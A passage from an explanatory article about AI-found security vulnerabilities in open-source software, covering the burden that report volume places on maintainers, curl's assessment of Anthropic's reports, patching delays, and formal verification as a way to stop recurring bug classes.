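| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Cornelißen's KIberschutz | 120 | about 96 | 80% |

Trail of Bits, the security company behind *Issues found*, also writes patches, and another 213 of its fixes were waiting for maintainers. KIberschutz checks every finding and adds reproducible evidence before it contacts a project. Both practices probably help, but the table can't show by how much, because the programmes cover different software and many of Anthropic's reports were only weeks old.

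Checking possible flaws takes a lot of human time. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found over 29,000 by October, but people had managed to review only about 6,000. Anthropic now offers projects free scans, and maintainers can choose to receive all findings unreviewed. Of the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by an outside security firm. If a maintainer needs three hours to assess each report, assessing all 5,087 would take about eight person-years, not counting the time to write patches.

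Some of that time is wasted. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Cornelißen says that curl now handles low- and medium-severity reports in public because of the "avalanche" of reports it receives.

Delays were already a problem in the spring. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, presumably not counting those still unpatched. Businesses patched their own code much faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a Claude security tool. AI can therefore speed up patching considerably when the people who receive the report are paid to fix the code and can release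 the fix themselves.

Galois sees the flood of bug reports as an argument for verification and calls a correctness proof "the last patch you need". Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month with the help of AI, and nobody knows how many remain. With a proof that a program cannot crash through one entry point, a maintainer would know that no more reports of such crashes are coming, at least on the modelled machine. That could save a lot of time over several years.

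To get that benefit, the maintainer first has to review the patches and agree with the specification. For example, if a library crashes only when another program passes it text without the final zero byte, the maintainer has to decide whether the bug is in the library or in the other program, since a prover can work with either answer.
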